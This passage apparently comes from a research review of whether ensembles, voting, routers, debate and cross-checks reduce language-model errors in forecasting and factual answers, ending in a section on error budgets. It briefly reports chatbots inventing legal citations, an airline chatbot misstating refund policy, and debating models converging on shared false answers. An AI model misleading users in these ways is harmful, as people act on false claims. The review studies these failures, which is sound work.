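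The best allocation had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure a model's contribution, the researchers compared this allocation with the best one without that model. Their scale gives 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, dropping the trained model by about 0.6, and dropping either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 by less than 0.1.

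Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other. The 1.7-point gain from Grok 4 is modest in absolute terms. On this logarithmic scale, it corresponds to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 1.2%, for example from 0.80 to 0.81.

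Mixed teams may have an advantage partly because averaging more runs reduces noise. Aitchison and colleagues ran each model three times and used the average of those runs in every allocation, so an allocation across four models drew on twelve runs and one across two models drew on six. The number of runs doesn't explain Grok 4's contribution, because the teams without it could also include four models.

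Peng and colleagues set themselves the harder task of matching the strongest model in a group using only weaker ones. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 ForecastBench questions that all its members had answered. For every pair of weaker models in each group, they learned weights on half of the questions and tested the weights on the other half.

| | Learned weights | Plain average |
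|---|---|---|
| Pairs at least as accurate as both members | 1,073 of 1,121 (96%) | 736 of 1,121 (66%) |
| Pairs at least as accurate as the group's strongest model | 315 of 1,121 (28%) | 70 of 1,121 (6%) |
| Groups with at least one pair that matched the strongest model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Larger combinations did not reliably help. With learned weights, at least one pair matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 for sets of three and 11 for sets of four or five. A pair matched the strongest model at a lower total price for input text in only 2 groups.

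### Winners chosen on the test questions

The figure of 11 groups out of 16 overstates what a user could expect from a pair, because a user has to choose the pair before the outcomes are known. Peng and colleagues learned the weights on separate questions, but they picked the winning pair in each group by its score on the test questions.

A pair that is truly worse than the strongest model by one standard error of the measured difference will still come out ahead in about 16% of tests. If a researcher tries ten such pairs with independent errors, at least one will come out ahead 82% of the time. The groups contained between 15 and 136 pairs, with an average of 70. Many pairs share a member, so 70 pairs offer far fewer than 70 independent chances, but the bias could still be considerable.

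Peng and colleagues also identified the strongest model by its test score. That model's score probably benefited from luck too, which works against the pairs. But each group had about five times as many pairs as models, so luck probably favoured the pairs overall. The 28% success rate across all pairs is a better guide because it doesn't depend on picking a winner among them. A user with past scores might choose a better pair than a random pick would give. A fair test of this would choose one pair per group using the training questions and score only that pair on the rest.

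Another problem is that the main experiment split the questions at random. Some ForecastBench questions have related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. These could fall on both sides of the split, so the test half wasn't fully new. The effect on the weights is probably small, because each pair of models has only two fitted weights.

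Selection is a greater concern in Aitchison and colleagues' study, which scored all 101 allocations on the same 113 questions and had no separate test set, so the best allocation's score is probably too high. A model's contribution also can't be negative, because the best team overall always scores at least as well as the best team without that model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each contributed less than 0.1 points, which is no evidence that either model helped. Grok 4's contribution is much larger, but the study gives no confidence intervals, and the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

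### Information or recalibration?

As in the encompassing tests, some of the gain from combining may come from better calibration. The largest improvement in Alur and colleagues' table came from extremizing the mean forecast with a factor of √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This helped because the system's forecasts were too cautious.

Alur and colleagues took the factor from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to the test questions. When they learned the correction from a different set of questions, it preserved more than half of the gain, with a score of 0.1104. They report 0.1076 for both the recalibrated mean and the full system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds after recalibration.

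In Peng and colleagues' data, the learned weights often reduced all the probabilities. In the five groups where the best pair had the clearest advantage, its weights totaled between 0.66 and 0.79. One of these pairs had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so two forecasts of 60% became a combined forecast of 41%. Lowering the forecasts improves the score if the models' probabilities tend to be too high.

In the group that includes this pair, 27 of the 28 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, when Peng and colleagues combined probabilities, but only 2 did when they combined log-odds. Their log-odds formula has no constant, so it can't turn two forecasts of 60% into one below 50%. If the pairs had succeeded mainly because each model had different information, the choice of formula should have mattered less.

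A second analysis, limited to groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, shows the same pattern. In it, 65 of 97 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, but the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79 in all nine groups. Pairs succeeded more often on finance than on politics. The strongest models in the finance groups scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score, so moving the forecasts closer to 50% might be enough to beat them.

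To check whether recalibration could explain their results, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but the best pair in only 2. Combining may therefore add something beyond recalibration, but they did not recalibrate the strongest model, and they compared the best of about a dozen single models with the best of about 70 pairs. Recalibrating the strongest model and the pairs in the same way would be a fairer test.

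On the 94 questions in Douven's study that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the plain mean of 15 models scored 0.313. A logistic regression that learned its weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Douven reports that both did better than every individual model.

However, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both the plain mean and the neural network. Pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50% could therefore account for 0.063 of the regression's 0.072 improvement on the mean. The remaining 0.009 is too small to distinguish from chance with 94 questions. If the regression's forecasts were typically 15 percentage points away from 50%, the standard error of its lead over the constant forecast would be about 0.015.

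The ranking of the claims is better evidence, because pulling every forecast towards one half doesn't change the order. The plain mean gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one with a frequency of 0.498, no better than guessing. The figure was 0.633 for the regression and 0.657 for the neural network. With 44 true claims and 50 false ones, the standard error for random guessing is about 0.06, so the regression was roughly 2.2 standard errors above chance. Learning the weights therefore seems to have kept some information that the plain mean lost.

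The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, as we would expect if its advantage came mainly from avoiding the mean's most confident mistakes. The neural network beat the mean on 62.

Douven argues that the gain comes from differences between the models' errors. The regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (rank correlation 0.48). The weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. With 15 models, this correlation falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

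Douven also found a simple formula that uses only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as well as the regression. But the formula can't produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, which protects it from large losses. His search drew on the original 208 questions, including about half of the clean ones, so this was not a test on new data.

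### Teams of bots against professionals

Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers enter bots, automated forecasting systems built on language models. It then compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions about future events. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The results below come from that comparison and from Metaculus's report on the second quarter of 2025. A negative score means the bots did worse.

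| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Wilson reported that the professionals' lead was only 0.26 points in summer 2026. Metaculus selected and combined the bots in much the same way in 2025 and 2026, so most of the improvement probably came from better bots.

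The spring 2026 tournament provides cleaner evidence on combining bots because the winners weren't selected on the test questions. Metaculus chose the top ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the teams on 99 other questions. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of more than ten did worse, and the median of all 173 bots clearly did worse than the median of the top ten. Metaculus warns that the differences between teams of up to ten are too noisy to identify a best size.

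These figures understate the total effect of combining forecasts, because many bots already do so internally. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, aggregates several runs. The best open-source entry, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of several leading models and includes Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with the others'.

The two teams scored nearly the same, but nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot individually. Combining forecasts may therefore have helped the bots more than the professionals. The evidence is weak because the individual scores overlapped widely and the ranking favored forecasters who answered more questions.

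Surveys of bot makers don't show a clear benefit from combining. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that aggregated several forecasts did slightly worse than those that didn't (a correlation of −0.19 with the score). Using several models also had a slightly negative correlation with the score (−0.10), and neither result was statistically significant. With 41 bots, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.13, so a modest benefit is still possible. The developers also differed in their models, research tools and hours of work, any of which could hide an effect.

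Metaculus's review of its earlier research is more positive. It recommends combining three to seven varied runs across model families and rates the evidence as strong. One reason it gives is that 86% of the prize winners who answered the fall 2025 survey combined forecasts. Metaculus counts 29 of the survey's 39 respondents as prize winners. A high rate among winners doesn't show that combining helped them, because combining may have been just as common among the others. The review also relies on the AIA Forecaster and on Mantic's work, so it doesn't independently confirm those results. Several developers did report that their bots got worse when they cut the number of forecasts per question to save money.

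### When combining helped

A plain average worked best when all its members were fairly accurate, which is why the small teams of top bots did better than the full field. Averaging helps little when the members have very little relevant information. In Douven's study, the ten cloud models had a mean score of 0.312 on the clean questions, and adding the five local models changed it only to 0.313.

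Repeated runs are an easy way to reduce noise, but most of the benefit comes from the first five to ten. After that, adding a similarly accurate model that makes different mistakes helps more than further runs. Grok 4 is the best candidate in these studies, although new releases may make a model's errors more or less similar to those of the others.

Learning a correction requires resolved questions similar to those the system will face. Moving forecasts away from 50% improved the AIA Forecaster, whereas Douven's models needed their forecasts moved towards 50%, and many of Peng and colleagues' pairs needed lower probabilities overall. A correction learned for one system could therefore harm another. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1 tended to score lower, though the correlation (−0.30) was not significant after adjusting for the number of features tested.

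Access to current information mattered more than any method of combining forecasts. On 64 live markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, and it combined several runs in both cases.

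## Do ensembles and cross-checks reduce error on settled facts?

Someone who asks several models the same factual question may want fewer errors than a typical model makes, fewer errors than the best model makes, or a warning when an answer is unreliable. A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. On average the models answered 74.6% correctly, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, making about 40% fewer errors than the average model but 65% more than the best one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that is true only for a user who already knows which model is best.

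### How often models share a wrong answer

A vote corrects errors only if the models' wrong answers are scattered. On the Colombian questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is expected by chance. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking at random from three wrong options would average 67%.

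*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides the broadest evidence, measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

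Even unrelated models would share more wrong answers than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Overlap above the random rate is therefore weak evidence that the models learned their errors from the same source. The cause makes little difference to a user who relies on a vote, since a plausible wrong option can win whether the models learned it from the same source or chose it independently.

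### Do faulty labels exaggerate shared error?

If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and all of them appear to make the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in the keys of popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions. It also found questions with no single best answer.

A few bad labels can change this measure a lot. Suppose the answer key for a four-option test is wrong on 3% of questions, and two equally accurate models make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. With a perfect key, the models would give the same answer on 33% of the questions they both got wrong.

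| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 89% |

Accurate models make few real mistakes, so bad labels account for most of the "errors" they share. This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. Kohli's nine models judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, and the label was the majority choice of 100 people. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "entailment", and all nine models answer "entailment", their answers count as nine errors. A third of the items came from the most disputed part of the data, so the panel's figure of 2.18 effective votes is probably too low for clear questions.

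However, most of the overlap in errors remained on clearer items. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 for all items. The panel had only 1.99 effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the labels did not depend on a divided crowd.

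*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* provides further evidence against bad labels being the main cause of shared error. The correlation between models' errors was 0.28 on its cleanest dataset, which consists of simple, curated statements with almost no labelling errors, and 0.24 on the dataset with the noisiest labels. If bad labels were the main cause, we would expect the correlation to be higher on the dataset with the noisiest labels.

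### The co-failure ceiling

A vote can't choose a right answer that no model has given. The same is true of a *router*, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The *co-failure rate* is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, and it sets a ceiling:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − co-failure rate.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, this rate can't be determined from the error correlations between pairs. In the earlier example of three models, each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, every pair had an error correlation of 0.25 in both cases. But all three models failed together on 8 questions in one case and on none in the other, so the ceilings were 92% and 100%. The majority vote did worse in the case with the higher ceiling, so a high ceiling doesn't mean that a vote can get near it.

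Pairwise error correlation is most misleading about joint failure in large pools. Suppose every model gets the same 4% of questions wrong, and each model errs independently with probability 12.5% on the rest. The error correlation between any two models is then only 0.22, but all the models still fail together on at least 4% of questions, however many models are added.

Chen measured the rate on several tests. The table gives 95% intervals for it.

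| Test | Models | Questions | Co-failure rate | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 15 | 200 | 3.0% (1.1–6.4%) | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 52 | 130 | 0% (0–3%) | 84.6% | 100% |

The MATH-500 figure rests on 17 questions. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.1%, and the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Some of the 17 questions may have a wrong answer key, which would look the same as all 67 models failing. There are few enough questions to check by hand.

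Only part of this evidence concerns settled facts in the ordinary sense. Mathematics and programming problems have definite answers, but models have to work them out. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond mix knowledge with reasoning. MMLU, an older set of academic questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, come closest to testing factual recall. Chen tested fifteen models on a mix of ARC-Challenge and two sets of mathematics problems, and all fifteen failed on the same 3.3% of the questions.

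The ceilings on multiple-choice tests also include lucky guesses. If 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. Some of those right answers may have been guesses, which no method could reliably pick out.

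Chen tested the effect of answer options by asking 79 of the GPQA-Diamond questions without them. The co-failure rate rose from about zero to 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five models graded the free answers, so grading errors may account for some of the increase. People usually ask chatbots questions without answer options, so the multiple-choice figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

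### Can a router find the right model?

On the mix that included MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the best of the 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly. A perfect router, which would always pick a model with the right answer if there was one, would have reached 96.7%. Chen trained several routers to choose a model from the text of the question. The best scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That was 9% of the possible gain, but the interval ran from −67% to 50%. Two routers with more elaborate designs did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini was also tried as a router, with a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model for every question.

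Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question is a weak predictor of which model will get it right. The test was small, and it covered only these 15 models because the data for the 67-model pool didn't include the questions' text. A router may work better when the models specialize in different subjects. The models in the Colombian test didn't, since they ranked in much the same order in all ten areas of law.

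### Combinations that beat the best model

Some combinations beat their best member. Rozza and colleagues' label-free weighting of nine small models scored 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best of the nine (95% interval for the gain, 0.5 to 3.6 points). A simple majority vote scored 63.0% because several of the models were very weak. When at least one model gave the right answer but that answer wasn't the most common, the majority vote selected it 6% of the time and the weighted combination selected it 56% of the time.

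The method also beat the best member in most smaller groups of the nine models, including 82% of the possible groups of three, 96% of the groups of five and all the groups of seven. These groups share members and questions, so the results aren't independent confirmations.

Most of the gain came from mathematics. The combination beat the best single model overall by 20 points on 120 word problems, which accounts for about 1.5 points of the 2.0-point overall gain. That model was weak at word problems, where a different model led. On the other 1,440 questions, from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a test of common sense, the gain was only about half a point. The result shows that good weights can compensate for weak members of a pool, but it is not much evidence that a pool is more accurate than its best member on factual questions.

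Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models for their diversity without looking at any test answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together, since responses with similar patterns compress better as a pair. To remove the effects of length and common characters, they compared each result with the result for the same responses after random shuffling.

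They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and tested the 200 most diverse on ten benchmarks. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random (95% interval for the difference 0.35 to 2.17). They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. These averages include mathematics and puzzles as well as factual tests such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Because the comparison is with other groups of five, it shows how to build a better group but not whether a group beats its best member.

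For an ensemble to reduce error, it seems important that its models have similar accuracy. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on MMLU-Pro and 2 points worse on the easier mix, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared a combination of three of them with three answers from the best model. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average, with gains ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how the questions were divided. On mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

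The largest reported gain is less trustworthy. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to choose among the answers of three small models, using the answers' similarity and the models' stated confidence and past accuracy. The program beat the best model by 4.6 points and the majority vote by 8.1. But the test had only 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Kallem also reports drawing 1,000 distinct questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817. If some questions appeared in both the training and the test data, the reported gain is too high.

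### Repeated answers and debate

Asking one model several times is the simplest form of ensemble, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Chen's comparison, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across different models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven open models judge the same 250 items repeatedly and found that repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting.

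Asking a model the same question several times can still help when its errors are partly random, as they often are in calculations. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared a single answer from a small model with a majority vote among several copies of it. Voting raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a second model. On professional medicine questions, the ones closest to factual recall, it added 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.6 for the second model, so the benefit on facts depends heavily on the model.

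In a *debate*, the models read each other's answers and may change their own. *Debate or Vote* found that a simple vote accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the majority answer of three models before and after they debated. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for Qwen and Gemma models, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. But debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three models gave the same wrong answer. Debate can therefore make agreement among the models a less reliable sign that they are right, even when it makes them slightly more accurate.

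Exchanging opinions sometimes moves a group of models towards a falsehood. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after being shown another model's confidence. The claims included myths, such as the three-second memory of goldfish. In simulations, groups of 10,000 based on four of the models usually became confident in the false claims, while groups based on the other four rejected them. Real groups of 12 gave similar results. Copies of Gemma-3-4B ended with an average confidence of 79% in false claims, compared with 14% for copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

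The outcome depended on the model's own tendency to drift up or down, and hardly at all on which participants could talk to each other. The participants exchanged little more than percentages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when models present evidence. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so current leading models may behave differently.

### How many errors does a cross-check miss?

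A *cross-check* uses one model's answer to test another's. Its blind spot is *false agreement*, in which both models accept the same false claim. Suppose the first model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, and let *r* be the correlation between these errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the rate of false agreement as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

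The first term is the overlap from independent errors, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5%, so the second model catches 95% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same 2.5%, and the second model catches only 75%. The share of false claims that both accept can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

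The formula also shows why a checker from a different developer may not help much. Suppose two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate, unrelated checker that lowers the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. But if the new checker accepted 26% of false claims, the rate would be back at 9.8%, even with the lower correlation.

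The measurements show much the same pattern. The study covered 15 open models from five families on five datasets. It read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

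Part of the reason is that two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, pairing across families lowered false agreement by about one point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A user would therefore learn more by measuring false agreement on a sample of labelled claims than by choosing a checker from a different family.

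The models' own yes-or-no answers shared more errors than the probes did. After an adjustment so that both accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

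*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar effect of shared error on grading. A model used as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

The contradiction check described earlier puts a lower bound on false agreement without using labels. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72."

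Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. This proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that contradictions in the models' own answers revealed 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But the models answered yes too often, which produces contradictions. Correcting for this lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a system to answer consistently therefore makes this check less useful, because the system can be wrong without contradicting itself.

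To find the false claims that checking for contradictions misses, the study trained a detector on the models' internal activity. On simple factual statements, reviewing the 10% of jointly accepted claims that the detector rated most suspicious would have found 78% of the false ones. The detector was much less accurate on datasets it hadn't been trained on. Using two models together gave no advantage over using the better one alone, and an ordinary probe trained to recognize true claims did better than the detector.

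### Checks against documents

Checking claims against a reliable document avoids the main weakness of cross-checking between models, because an official text isn't affected by a model's misconceptions. The document can also supply a right answer that no model gave, so the co-failure ceiling doesn't apply.

The Colombian study shows where such checks would help. Two of its ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that the models hadn't seen, and another depended on a recent court ruling. In the written answers, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or didn't exist. Looking up each citation would catch the invented ones without a second model, but someone would still have to judge whether a real provision supports the answer.

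Retrieval doesn't remove all errors. Manrique and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and others of commercial legal research tools, including products from Lexis and Westlaw, that retrieve documents before answering. These tools answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time. Another study found that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 answered more than half of its legal questions incorrectly, but the two studies used different questions, and all of these systems are now old.

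A tool can retrieve the wrong document, misread the right one or rely on a source that contains errors. Two models that search the same web pages can repeat the same error, so retrieval makes a check more independent only if the source is better than what the models learned in training.

### Knowing when to abstain

Agreement among models is more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for producing better answers. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity therefore separated reliable answers from unreliable ones fairly well. But it was far weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been, because independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

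The panel's majority vote was barely more accurate than its best member, scoring 72.0% against 71.8%. The average member scored 67.5%. On Kohli's other three datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Under the earlier scoring scheme with a 90% threshold, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. Answering all 1,000 items with the majority's choice would score about −1,800, while answering only the unanimous ones would score about +29. That gain is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy on the unanimous items runs from about 88% to 94%. With a 95% threshold, the panel would have scored better by answering none of the items.

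Unanimity was more reliable on the Colombian law questions. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Three of those five may not have been fair tests, because one relied on a missing document, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine.

Disagreement among the models was a much weaker sign of error for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was wrong on 24 of the 205 questions that divided the models, or 12%, only slightly above its overall error rate of 9.5%. With 15 models of very different quality, most disagreements come from mistakes by the weaker ones. A user who wants warnings about a strong model's errors should therefore compare it with other strong models. The model's own stated confidence may also warn of errors, so a fair test would compare the two methods when each leaves the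 same number of questions unanswered.

A stricter voting rule isn't automatically better either. When Tieman and Markou required four of five models to agree, the diverse groups declined to answer more often than the randomly chosen ones but were no more accurate when they did answer. The diverse groups had done better under a simple majority because they outvoted errors, but when two dissenting models can block an answer, they lose much of that advantage by abstaining.

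## How is an error budget set and checked?

Cross-checks and abstention still let some false claims through, so whoever runs a system has to decide how much harm from them is acceptable. An *error budget* is a limit on that harm over a stated period. The expected harm is

number of claims × error rate × cost of a false claim,

added up over classes of claims that differ in severity. Econometricians don't normally use the term and would call this quantity an expected loss.

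The term "error budget" comes from reliability engineering. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, gives the example of a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% success, so it can fail 250 requests that day. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out, and then they pause releases. Measurement science has a similar tool, the uncertainty budget, which lists each source of uncertainty in a measurement and its contribution to the total.

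False claims are harder to count than failed requests because they look like true ones. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public failures of deployed systems and found that 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's policy did not allow this, and no part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against the policy.

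### A budget for a million claims

Suppose a health information service makes 900,000 routine claims a month, such as a clinic's opening hours, and 100,000 serious ones, such as drug doses. A user who acts on a false routine claim suffers 1 unit of harm, and one who acts on a false serious claim suffers 500. The operator sets a budget of 5,000 units of harm a month.

A false claim causes harm only if the model makes it, the checker misses it and a user acts on it. Suppose 10% of the model's routine claims and 1% of its serious ones are false. Suppose also that 5% of routine claims and 1% of serious ones are blind spots, which the checker would pass whether or not they were true, and that users act on half the false claims that reach them.

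The harm depends on how often the model's errors fall in the checker's blind spots, which the earlier formula for false agreement gives.

| Errors and blind spots | Routine false claims reaching users | Serious false claims reaching users | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4,500 (0.5%) | 10 (0.01%) | 4,750 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 22,200 (2.5%) | 307 (0.31%) | 87,800 |
| Worst case | 45,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) | 272,500 |

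An operator who assumed independence would expect to stay just within the budget. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured average correlations close to 0.3 for pairs of open models. At a correlation of 0.3, the harm is almost 18 times the budget. Most of the excess comes from the serious class, where the correlation multiplies the number of undetected errors by 31, compared with 5 in the routine class. An operator who assumes independence can underestimate undetected errors by a larger factor when errors are rarer.

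Multiplying the rates gives the right result if the operator measures each one on the claims that got past the previous stage. If the model gets 10% of routine claims wrong and the checker misses 25% of those errors, then 10% × 25% = 2.5% of routine claims are undetected errors, however correlated the model's and checker's errors are. Likewise, the rate at which users act on errors has to be measured on the errors the checker missed, because users may be especially likely to act on errors plausible enough to get past the checker.

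A different rule applies when a failure at any one stage is enough to cause harm. The total failure rate is then at most the sum of the stages' failure rates, even if the failures are not independent. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) uses this rule to divide a 10% error allowance equally between two stages.

### How many clean claims does a limit require?

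In the example, the budget allows the serious class an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 after checking. To verify this, the operator can draw a random sample of the serious claims that reach users and have people label them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

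3/*n*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 claims without an error, while the routine limit of 0.5% requires 600.

A system that only just meets the limit will almost always fail this test. At a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 claims contains three errors on average and has none only 5% of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 fails 26% of the time. The operator can allow for errors by drawing a larger sample, about 47,000 claims to allow one error or 78,000 to allow three. The operator has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding claims until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad system by luck.

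A small sample with no errors is weak evidence about rare errors. Kaur compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Finding no harm on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, so it barely helps to distinguish them. A published rate of 0% can be even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that, without a denominator and a rounding rule, such a rate doesn't establish that there were no errors.

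Testing the checker separately still requires a large sample. To show that the checker misses at most 1% of the model's serious errors, the operator must test it on about 300 such errors, and it must catch them all. Since only 1% of serious claims are false, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 labelled claims. Inventing false claims would be less work, but invented errors may be easier to catch than the model's own.

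*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 method for systems that fail only when several components fail together. The method adds up the components' clean tests without assuming that the components fail independently, so 15,000 clean tests of each of two components would give the same bound as 30,000 clean tests of the whole system. It doesn't help in the example, because the model and the checker each make errors too often to pass thousands of tests in a row.

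### Claims from the same answer

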